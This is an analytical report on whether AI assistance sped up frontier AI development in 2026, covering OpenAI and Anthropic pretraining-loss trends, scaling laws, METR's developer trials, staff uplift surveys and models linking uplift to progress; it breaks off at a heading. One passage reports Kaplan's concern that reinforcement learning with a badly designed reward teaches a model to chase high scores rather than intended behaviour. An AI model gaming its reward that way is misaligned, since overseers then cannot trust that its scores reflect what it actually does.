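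METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret it. Even a reader who fully trusts METR therefore has only a tentative estimate of AI's share. Publishing the evidence would let other researchers weigh the interpretations themselves, but it might not end the disagreement over that share.

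Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for the investigation. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see the full assessment and whatever else the company knows.

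## Trends in pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 22 November 2026, less than three weeks after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of its base models, a measure of progress that does not depend on benchmark tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on. The loss fell slowly from 2022 to 2025 and then about seven times as fast from early 2026. The public capability indices did not change slope in early 2026.

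### How log-perplexity works

A base model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how testers summarize these probabilities as log-perplexity. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. A lower log-perplexity is better.

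If a model gives the three tokens of a short passage probabilities of 80, 50 and 10 percent, the negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.07. If a better model raises the 10 percent to 20 percent, the average falls to 0.84. Raising the 80 percent to 90 percent instead would have lowered the average by only 0.04, since the first model already gave that token a high probability.

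Log-perplexity does not saturate the way benchmarks do, because a slightly better predictor still gets a slightly lower figure. It has a floor above zero, since part of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect predictor, such as the name a programmer will pick for a variable. But models approach that floor gradually.

Pretraining loss depends on the test text and on how the model splits it into tokens, so a comparison between models is fair only if they use the same text and split it the same way.

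#### What the measure leaves out

Testers measure loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning. They measure it on direct predictions, so it does not reflect any gains from using extra computation to reason before answering. OpenAI acknowledges that written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

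Anthropic later compared the losses of some OpenAI models with their scores on its own index, the AECI. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these values:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. At Anthropic's old pace, a gain of that size would take about a year and a half. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A chart of loss alone would not show most of what OpenAI achieved between May 2024 and April 2025.

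### OpenAI's figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that accompanied the data, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a vast amount of text. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because text it can predict takes fewer bits to store. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team already thought of pretraining as compression and preferred loss to task-based benchmarks, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

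Pachocki also favours the metric for practical reasons. It summarises broad ability in one number, it can give warning of abilities nobody has tested yet, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. He wants companies to agree on "common limits" and not to go below a given loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

OpenAI measured 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Because the code is private, the models could not have memorised it from the public internet. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November reached 0.732. The geometric mean probability assigned to the correct next token was 37 percent for GPT-3.5, 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

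#### METR's fit

METR fitted a two-piece line to the released models, leaving out the unreleased one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) puts the breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the breakpoint and by about 0.156 per year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

METR puts the ratio at roughly 4 to 10, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). One likely reason for the wide range is that loss did not fall steadily before the break. It dropped by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 from GPT-4 to o3, two years later. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz sees little change even up to GPT-5.2,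 almost three years after GPT-4. Starting the series at GPT-4 would give a flatter early line and a higher ratio.

Whether loss keeps falling this steeply could matter soon. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. From the unreleased model's 0.732, loss would reach 0.70 in two and a half months at the new pace and in about a year and a half at the old one. His expectation is much less secure than the loss measurements, since, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

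#### Possible measurement errors

The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out code set is small. A small set may not represent other text, but it is less likely to create a bend by chance, because every model predicts the same tokens and any unusually hard passage affects all of them.

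Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, and its loss figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens raise the average loss per token because the same text is divided into fewer of them. If GPT-4o's tokens were 5 percent longer on this code, its loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 per GPT-4 token. Loss would then have improved during the apparently flat stretch, and the true slope ratio would be lower than 7.1. But the change came almost two years before the break, so it cannot explain why loss fell so quickly afterwards.

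The choice of test text is a more serious problem. Raschka expects some gains in pretraining to come from dull work such as choosing how much code to train on. If OpenAI increased the share of code for its 2026 models, those models could have become much better at predicting code without improving as much on other text. Newer models were also trained on text about newer programming tools, which would help them predict any recent code in the test set. OpenAI could check both possibilities by publishing the losses of the same 13 models on several other kinds of text.

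### What scaling laws predict

Researchers have found that pretraining loss usually follows a scaling law, a formula that predicts it from the resources used in training:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and E is the floor that no model can go below. C is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Each tenfold increase in C removes a fixed fraction of the gap between L and E.

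If the gap is 0.40 and each tenfold increase in effective compute removes a tenth of what remains, the first increase lowers the loss by 0.040, the second by 0.036 and the third by 0.032. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, these are also the yearly falls. With steady growth in resources, a scaling law therefore predicts that loss will fall more and more slowly, but OpenAI's loss fell faster and faster.

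The formula also gives a sense of how large a change OpenAI's data would require. At a given level of loss, the speed of the fall is proportional to the growth rate of effective compute (more precisely, of its logarithm). For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, that growth rate has to be 7.1 times as high:

- If effective compute had been growing threefold a year before the break, it would now have to grow about 2,400-fold a year (3^7.1).
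- If it had been growing by only 30 percent a year, it would now have to grow about sixfold a year (1.3^7.1).

New chips and better algorithms could not plausibly combine to produce the first result, but a large developer could easily achieve the second. The calculation suggests that the slow period was the unusual one, and that OpenAI's base models had been improving far more slowly than its resources allowed. The calculation is rough because new training methods or different data can change the constants.

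Larger training runs could account for some of the fall, but OpenAI did not publish the compute used for each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of the date. A model would lie on the same curve as its predecessors there if its loss were lower only because of a larger run, and below the curve if better methods or data had lowered it.

### Two years of research arriving at once

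In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw thinks that publicly known events explain most of the bend. On this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its researchers kept finding improvements during that time, but no successful large model combined them. Around March 2026, the company solved its problems with a model codenamed Spud and applied the accumulated research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition.

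OpenAI would also have had more computing power by then than its base models had been using, so it could make further increases in quick succession. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months, which leaves enough time for another.

gw does not claim to know that this is true. The argument is that it should be the default explanation until somebody finds evidence against it, and that METR should have included it in its analysis.

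A backlog of improvements could produce a large slope ratio with no acceleration in research. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by 0.149, an average of 0.041 a year. If OpenAI's researchers had found improvements at that constant pace, but most of them had reached no base model until 2026, loss would have stayed nearly flat for three years and then dropped steeply to the same level it would have reached through a steady decline.

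The backlog account is also compatible with AI assistance. For example, AI could have helped OpenAI's researchers find out why the earlier training runs had failed, or combine two years of improvements more quickly. But the two accounts lead to different expectations, and several kinds of evidence could help distinguish them.

- **Later models.** A backlog runs out. If it caused the bend, the fall should slow towards something like 0.04 a year once OpenAI has used up its old ideas and spare compute. Sustained AI assistance would keep the fall steep. The unreleased November model was already 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra, so the fall had not ended by then, although the company may not release that model for some months.
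- **The dates of the ideas.** OpenAI knows when its researchers discovered each improvement that went into Spud and its successors. If most of them date from 2024 or early 2025, AI agents can have contributed little to finding them.
- **Small test runs.** OpenAI could train small models with the best methods it had at different dates, using the same compute and data budget each time. Steady gains through 2024 and 2025 would support the backlog account, and a sharp rise in the rate of improvement in 2026 would count against it.
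- **Unreleased models from the slow years.** The losses of the failed runs would show how much progress is missing from the chart of released models.

The same tests would not be enough to show that AI caused a fast rate of discovery in 2026, because hiring more researchers or giving them more compute for experiments can also speed up discovery. To show that AI was the cause, OpenAI would need records of which work its staff could not have done, or would have done more slowly, without AI.

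### Anthropic's loss curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's pretraining losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as the basis for a shared limit.

机器之心 reports these values from Kaplan's charts:

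| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
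| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies used different test data, so Anthropic's lower losses are not evidence that its models predict text better. Changes of slope are easier to compare. After Kaplan's post, METR updated its analysis and judged that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than in OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, one possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

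In Kaplan's figures, Anthropic's pretraining loss fell by an average of about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by about 0.04 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. The later rate is roughly twice the earlier one, or about 1.6 times if Mythos Preview is dated from February, when Anthropic's staff first had a version of it.

This comparison favours gw's account of OpenAI's bend. The two companies' best released models had similar scores on Anthropic's index in November, so their researchers probably had AI assistants of similar quality. If AI assistance explained most of a sevenfold change at OpenAI, Anthropic's loss should have bent more than it did. A backlog explains the difference more easily, because Anthropic's loss had no comparable three-year standstill. AI may still have roughly doubled the pace at both companies, with the backlog accounting for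 the rest of the change at OpenAI.

Larger training runs probably don't explain Anthropic's progress. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including those at the frontier, each took less than 10^26 computing operations to train, and many took far less. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability over the past few years to better algorithms.

#### Reinforcement learning arriving late

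Loss can also help test another explanation of the bend in Anthropic's index. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the industry's acceleration, which Epoch AI dates to April 2024, came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's frontier bent only in late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist suggests that the later bend could be the same effect of reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year or more after OpenAI.

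Gains from reinforcement learning should raise a company's index without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 fit this pattern very well, but Anthropic's fit it only partly. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, so some large gains came after pretraining. But Mythos Preview's loss was 0.029 below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and the unreleased models' losses were lower still. Delayed reinforcement learning may have started Anthropic's acceleration, but better pretraining also contributed to the later scores.

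#### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. It would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended behaviour.

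He adds that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, since customers do not pay for low loss. A company could change how it lowers the learning rate near the end of training, or add a second training objective, and still get an equally good model after reinforcement learning. Companies may also make these changes for ordinary reasons, which makes trends harder to interpret because loss can shift without any change in what the finished models can do.

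### Why the indices have no matching bend

The slope of OpenAI's loss changed sevenfold, but METR found no break at the corresponding time in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues presented in November. A break might have been expected, since better prediction should help with most tasks.

OpenAI's scores on Anthropic's index do not follow its loss either. From GPT-4o to o3, they rose by about 24 points a year while loss hardly moved. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, they rose by about 17 points a year while loss fell by 0.141. (The later period includes some months before the fall began.)

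On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis in a research note. METR reviews research notes less thoroughly than its reports, and they do not necessarily represent its view. The researchers propose that models differ both in how well their base models predict, which loss measures, and in how effectively they use many tokens of output, for instance to reason through a problem or correct their mistakes. The ECI and the MCI let models use output flexibly, so progress in either respect can raise a score.

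The hypothesis is that the balance between better predictions and better use of output has changed over time at OpenAI. Suppose an index rises by 14 points every year. In 2025, better predictions might contribute 2 of those points and better use of output 12. In 2026, the contributions might be 9 and 5. Loss would then fall much faster in 2026, while the index rose at the same rate as before.

This requires gains from using output to shrink around when pretraining sped up. That would be a convenient coincidence, though two things could explain it. Reinforcement learning started from a small share of compute and could not keep growing so quickly, and OpenAI may have moved staff and computers back to pretraining once it knew how to make progress there.

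A given fall in loss may also add fewer index points than it used to. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the whole fall in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would add 51 points. Adding the 22 points that o3 gained with almost no change in loss would give Astra a score of about 200, but it scored 176.4. Either a given fall in loss now adds fewer points, or reinforcement learning adds less to a stronger base model, or part of GPT-4.5's lead came from something other than its lower loss. In all three cases, a loss that falls seven times as fast does not mean that capability is growing seven times as fast.

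Researchers could test the METR hypothesis by making OpenAI's models answer without written reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, scores without reasoning should start to rise faster in early 2026, even though scores with reasoning do not. OpenAI has found that its models can complete more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, which fits the hypothesis. A stronger test would be to give every model in the series the same questions and check whether the slope of their scores changes in February 2026.

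## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up researchers

Index scores and pretraining losses measure what a company's models can do, but not how much of the development work AI did. To attribute a steeper trend to AI, an analyst needs an estimate of uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher gets done in a given time. With an uplift of 2, a month's work with AI equals two months' work without it. The direct evidence on uplift comes from randomised trials, surveys and counts of code.

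These sources are hard to combine. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used only five. The trials also tested software developers, whose work overlaps with AI researchers' work but includes less planning and interpreting of experiments.

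### METR's randomised trials

Early trials of coding assistants found clear gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites one in which developers writing a small web server were 55.8 percent more productive with AI. A larger trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found an average gain of 26 percent. But *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that the gain was mostly among junior developers, and senior developers who knew their codebase well gained little or nothing.

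METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, tested people of the second kind. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When the developers could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

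Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers nevertheless believed that it had made them about 20 percent faster.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reports the results as changes in the time a task takes, so a negative number is a speed-up. The last column converts these changes into uplift.

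| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Taken at face value, the late-2025 results are compatible with no speed-up. METR thinks AI was probably speeding these developers up by then, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up.

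#### Why the later trial probably understates the gain

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, which removed the people with the highest expectations of AI. Among those who stayed, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

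Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to 9 hours and the other two to 2 hours. Across all ten, AI saves 24 percent of the developer's time. If the developer submits only the first eight to a trial, the measured saving is 10 percent.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some participants didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

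The estimate could instead overstate the gain from AI if the work done with it was worse. Developers said that the quality of the finished work sometimes differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote. METR considers this less serious than the missing people and tasks, and thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound.

The bias also has limits, since only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for evidence of how large the bias is in the tasks that developers did submit. Developers had predicted how much AI would help with each one. TFD estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall, 12 percent on tasks where developers expected a large benefit, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. The larger speed-up on tasks where developers expected more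 benefit supports METR's account of the bias. But the missing tasks would have to be very different from the submitted ones to bring the average uplift close to 2x.

METR's two trials remain the most recent randomised evidence on experienced developers. Repeating them is getting harder because the better AI becomes, the more people give up by working without it. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everybody the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the tasks best suited to AI, but would be less like their normal work. Assigning each person to work either entirely with or entirely without AI would also prevent this, though even more people might refuse to take part.

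### What researchers say about their own productivity

Surveys can cover the newest models and people inside AI companies at little cost, but they rely on respondents to imagine how their work would have gone without AI.

#### Speed and value

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, 87 software engineers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the median reported gains in value were between 1.4-fold and twofold.

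The speedup in people's work can differ from the increase in its value because people take on different tasks once AI makes those tasks faster. METR gives the example of somebody who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI does not speed up the rest of their work, the whole week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI. But they would probably not have built the website without AI, so their work may be only slightly more valuable than before.

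METR asked respondents three questions to measure value: how long it would have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI; how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to replace them; and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. Answers to the first and third should have roughly matched but differed meaningfully, so even careful wording leaves some uncertainty about what people had in mind.

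The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview came from a March 2026 survey of 130 employees on its research teams. They estimated their output with the model relative to having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The fourfold figure is the geometric mean of their estimates, and Anthropic gives a median of about the same size. Because the comparison is with no AI, the figure includes gains that earlier models already provided, so it does not mean that Mythos Preview quadrupled the output of people who had been using Opus 4.6.

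The table compares these questions with the one in Anthropic's informal Slack polls of October 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of their work | 1.4 to 2 |
| METR, early 2026 | The same people | Speed | 3 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 130 research employees | Output on projects they would have done anyway | 4 |
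| Slack polls, October 2026 | Anthropic staff who reacted with an emoji | Speed at their own work | 12 |

Anthropic's March question should exclude projects like the website, since nobody would have built it without AI, but respondents may not have applied the restriction. Anthropic suspects that many did not think carefully about such details, and expects the true uplift in March to have been somewhat below 4. If respondents were in effect reporting speed, a rough correction can be taken from METR's results, in which the value figures were between about half and two-thirds of the speed figure. The same proportions would reduce Anthropic's 4 to between 1.9 and 2.7.

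#### How far people overestimate

METR's early-2025 trial is a rare case where developers estimated their own speed-up and also had it measured. They thought they were working at about 1.2 times their normal speed, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.4. Dividing Anthropic's figure of 4 by 1.4 gives about 2.8. But nobody knows whether the error grows or shrinks as the tools improve, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI than those developers had.

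METR's respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Developers in the trial believed in a similar benefit, but the trial found that they were wrong. For March 2026, the survey's median estimate was 2, and the forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. The rise is more credible than the level, because a constant exaggeration would cancel out when comparing the years. However, respondents may remember older tools as worse than they seemed at the time, which would exaggerate the rise.

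Several details of the survey suggest that respondents exaggerated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. For two of them, it could see public results of their work, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

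Survey results also depend on who responds. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to finish. Anthropic's earlier surveys had fewer than 20 respondents each. The LessWrong user wunan highlighted the one for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. A mean that far above the median usually comes from a few very high answers, which can greatly raise the average of a small group.

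#### Replacing a junior researcher

Anthropic also asked 18 employees whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One said it already could, and four thought it had a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspects that both numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents, as they did after similar discussions about the previous model.

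One positive answer from 18 people is statistically compatible with anywhere from almost none to about a quarter of the wider staff agreeing. The respondents' reasons are more informative. They thought the model fell short in research taste, managing ambiguous week-long tasks, checking its own work and understanding the organisation's priorities. A model can lack all of these and still make a researcher much faster, so the result does not contradict an uplift of 4. It suggests that the gain came from people delegating parts of their work.

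### Counting merged code

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) points out that what developers report need not match what they deliver. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as many lines of code per day into the company's codebase as they had in 2024. The number had been flat from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the merged code. Anthropic says the factor of 8 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

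#### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure would imply about researchers' overall output. (Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.) The calculation starts from the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

Y = N^β × O^(1−β)

Y is research output, N is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work, such as planning and writing, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Y, N and O all equal 1 before AI. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding, so β is 0.5. If AI raises N to 8 and leaves O at 1, research output rises to 8^0.5, or 2.83. Each doubling of code raises output by 41 percent.

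The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that extra code can make up for a lack of other work to a particular degree. Kwa therefore tried a more general version, in which that degree depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ = 1. At lower values, extra code helps less unless other work increases too.

| σ | Speed-up in coding needed for 8 times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Uplift |
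|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with σ, which measures how easily code substitutes for other work, because the amount of code already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, they spend less time coding, so AI must have made them extremely fast at it to reach eight times the output, and they have much more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they reach the same output with a smaller speed-up by coding for most of the day. The result is also partly luck, because an eightfold increase is close to the roughly 7.4-fold increase at which the calculation is least sensitive to σ.

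The estimated uplift is much more sensitive to β. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median answer among people he asked, and says he is very uncertain about it. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the uplift would be 1.7 for researchers who used to spend a quarter of their time coding, exactly 2 for those who spent a third, and 4.3 for those who spent 70 percent.

#### Is the new code worth as much?

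The calculation treats a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2024, but AI often needs more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Taking a middle value of 1.83, Kwa reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. When he also allows for AI speeding up routine code more than critical code, the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08.

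Some of the code also matters little for research. Kwa's colleagues at METR generate web dashboards and diagrams that they would never have made by hand. Anthropic reports that Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in April 2026, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes may well have been useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so they are worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

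Kwa's formula accounts for extra code being less valuable, provided that people divide their time sensibly. They may not, because an employee who enjoys writing code with AI may keep doing it after it stops helping the research.

Anthropic's count also covers everyone who merged code in the past year, including people outside research. Improving a billing system or adding an app feature does not improve the next model. Kwa accepts that the effect on research would be smaller if the gains were concentrated in other jobs.

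His METR colleague Nate Rush gives these objections more weight. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. In the Cobb-Douglas case, that gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa thinks an uplift below 2 would require these effects to be very large, and his central estimate is about 2.5. He also notes that AI probably helps with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the figure of 2.83 would rise to 3.2.

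Anthropic could settle part of this disagreement with records it already has. For instance, it could separate research code from product code and estimate how many lines could be deleted without changing what the code does.

### How large the uplift was at each change of slope

For explaining a bend, the uplift at a particular date matters more than the uplift today. Kwa reads quarterly values from Anthropic's chart, and applying the Cobb-Douglas formula to them gives a rough history of uplift. The last column divides the amount of code by 1.83 to adjust for AI-written code being longer.

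| Period | Code per contributor, relative to 2021–2024 | Implied uplift | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| January to March 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| April to June 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

The evidence on uplift, like the short time horizons of the period, suggests that AI tools did not cause the 2024 steepening in the public index. Code output per engineer at Anthropic did not rise that year, and experienced developers were still slower with AI in early 2025. Older trials found larger gains, but mostly for junior developers.

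By late 2025, when Anthropic's slope changed, uplift was probably above 1 but still modest. The corrected value of 1.2 for the last quarter matches METR's result for returning developers, although METR's trial probably understates the gain. The 1.2 may be too high, because it is corrected only for length and many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code at the time. Anthropic had also done much of the work on its November and February models before that quarter, with weaker tools. AI could have contributed to the start of the acceleration, but given these figures, it is unlikely to have been the main cause. METR reached a similar judgement from its evidence inside the company.

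The evidence for a large uplift begins in early 2026. Kwa's estimate, the figures implied by Rush's objections and the corrected survey answers mostly fall between 1.6x and 2.8x, so about 2x is a reasonable guess for Anthropic's researchers that spring. No randomised trial has tested this estimate, and overall progress would have sped up by less.

An uplift of that size came early enough to affect the models Anthropic finished in the second half of 2026. It is much less certain whether the uplift kept growing over the summer. The published code counts end in June, and the main public evidence of further growth is the jump in self-reports from 4 to 12, but the polls asked different questions and probably reached different people.

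## Models that turn faster research work into faster progress

An uplift of about 2 does not double a company's overall progress. Estimates of the uplift needed to do so range from about 3.5 to about 40, depending on the model of research an analyst uses.

### From uplift to slope

The calculation starts from effective compute:

effective compute = K × A

Within a family of models, each tenfold increase in training compute (K) adds a roughly fixed number of index points. If tenfold gains in effective compute do the same, the slope of the index is proportional to the growth rate of K plus the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A).

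Researchers raise A by thinking of improvements, writing the code for them and testing them on experiment compute. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, combines labour and experiment compute in a Cobb-Douglas formula:

R = L^0.55 × X^0.45

R is research effort, L is labour and X is experiment compute, each relative to what the company would have without AI. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles research effort. Doubling labour alone raises it by 46 percent. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

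The last formula turns effort into progress:

growth rate of A = c × R × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A raises the effort needed for the same percentage growth in A by 41 percent. Before AI helped much, companies could keep A growing steadily only by adding people and chips fast enough to supply the extra effort required.

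At the moment when uplift rises to U, A has not yet changed, so software progress speeds up by a factor of U^0.55 if experiment compute stays on its old path. If s is the share of overall progress that came from software before AI helped, the progress multiplier is:

P = s × U^0.55 + (1 − s)

#### A worked example

Suppose a company's index rises by 15 points a year, with half of the gain from software and half from larger training runs. AI then gives the company's researchers an uplift of 4. Since 4^0.55 is about 2.1, software now contributes 16.1 points a year instead of 7.5. Larger training runs still contribute 7.5, so the slope rises to 23.6 points a year, about 1.6 times the old one.

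Greenblatt puts the software share at two-thirds, which gives a multiplier of about 1.75. But he considered it very unlikely that Claude Mythos Preview had given Anthropic's staff an uplift of 4 as the formula defines it. The company would have to be indifferent between having its AI tools and having every employee work four times as fast without them, at everything from coding to meetings. Quadrupling the number of employees would help much less, because many people working in parallel cannot replace one person who works faster. Doing 90 percent of the work with AI also does not amount to an uplift of 10. In April, Greenblatt guessed that the uplift was about 1.55, for which the formula gives a multiplier of 1.2.

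### How much uplift a doubling requires

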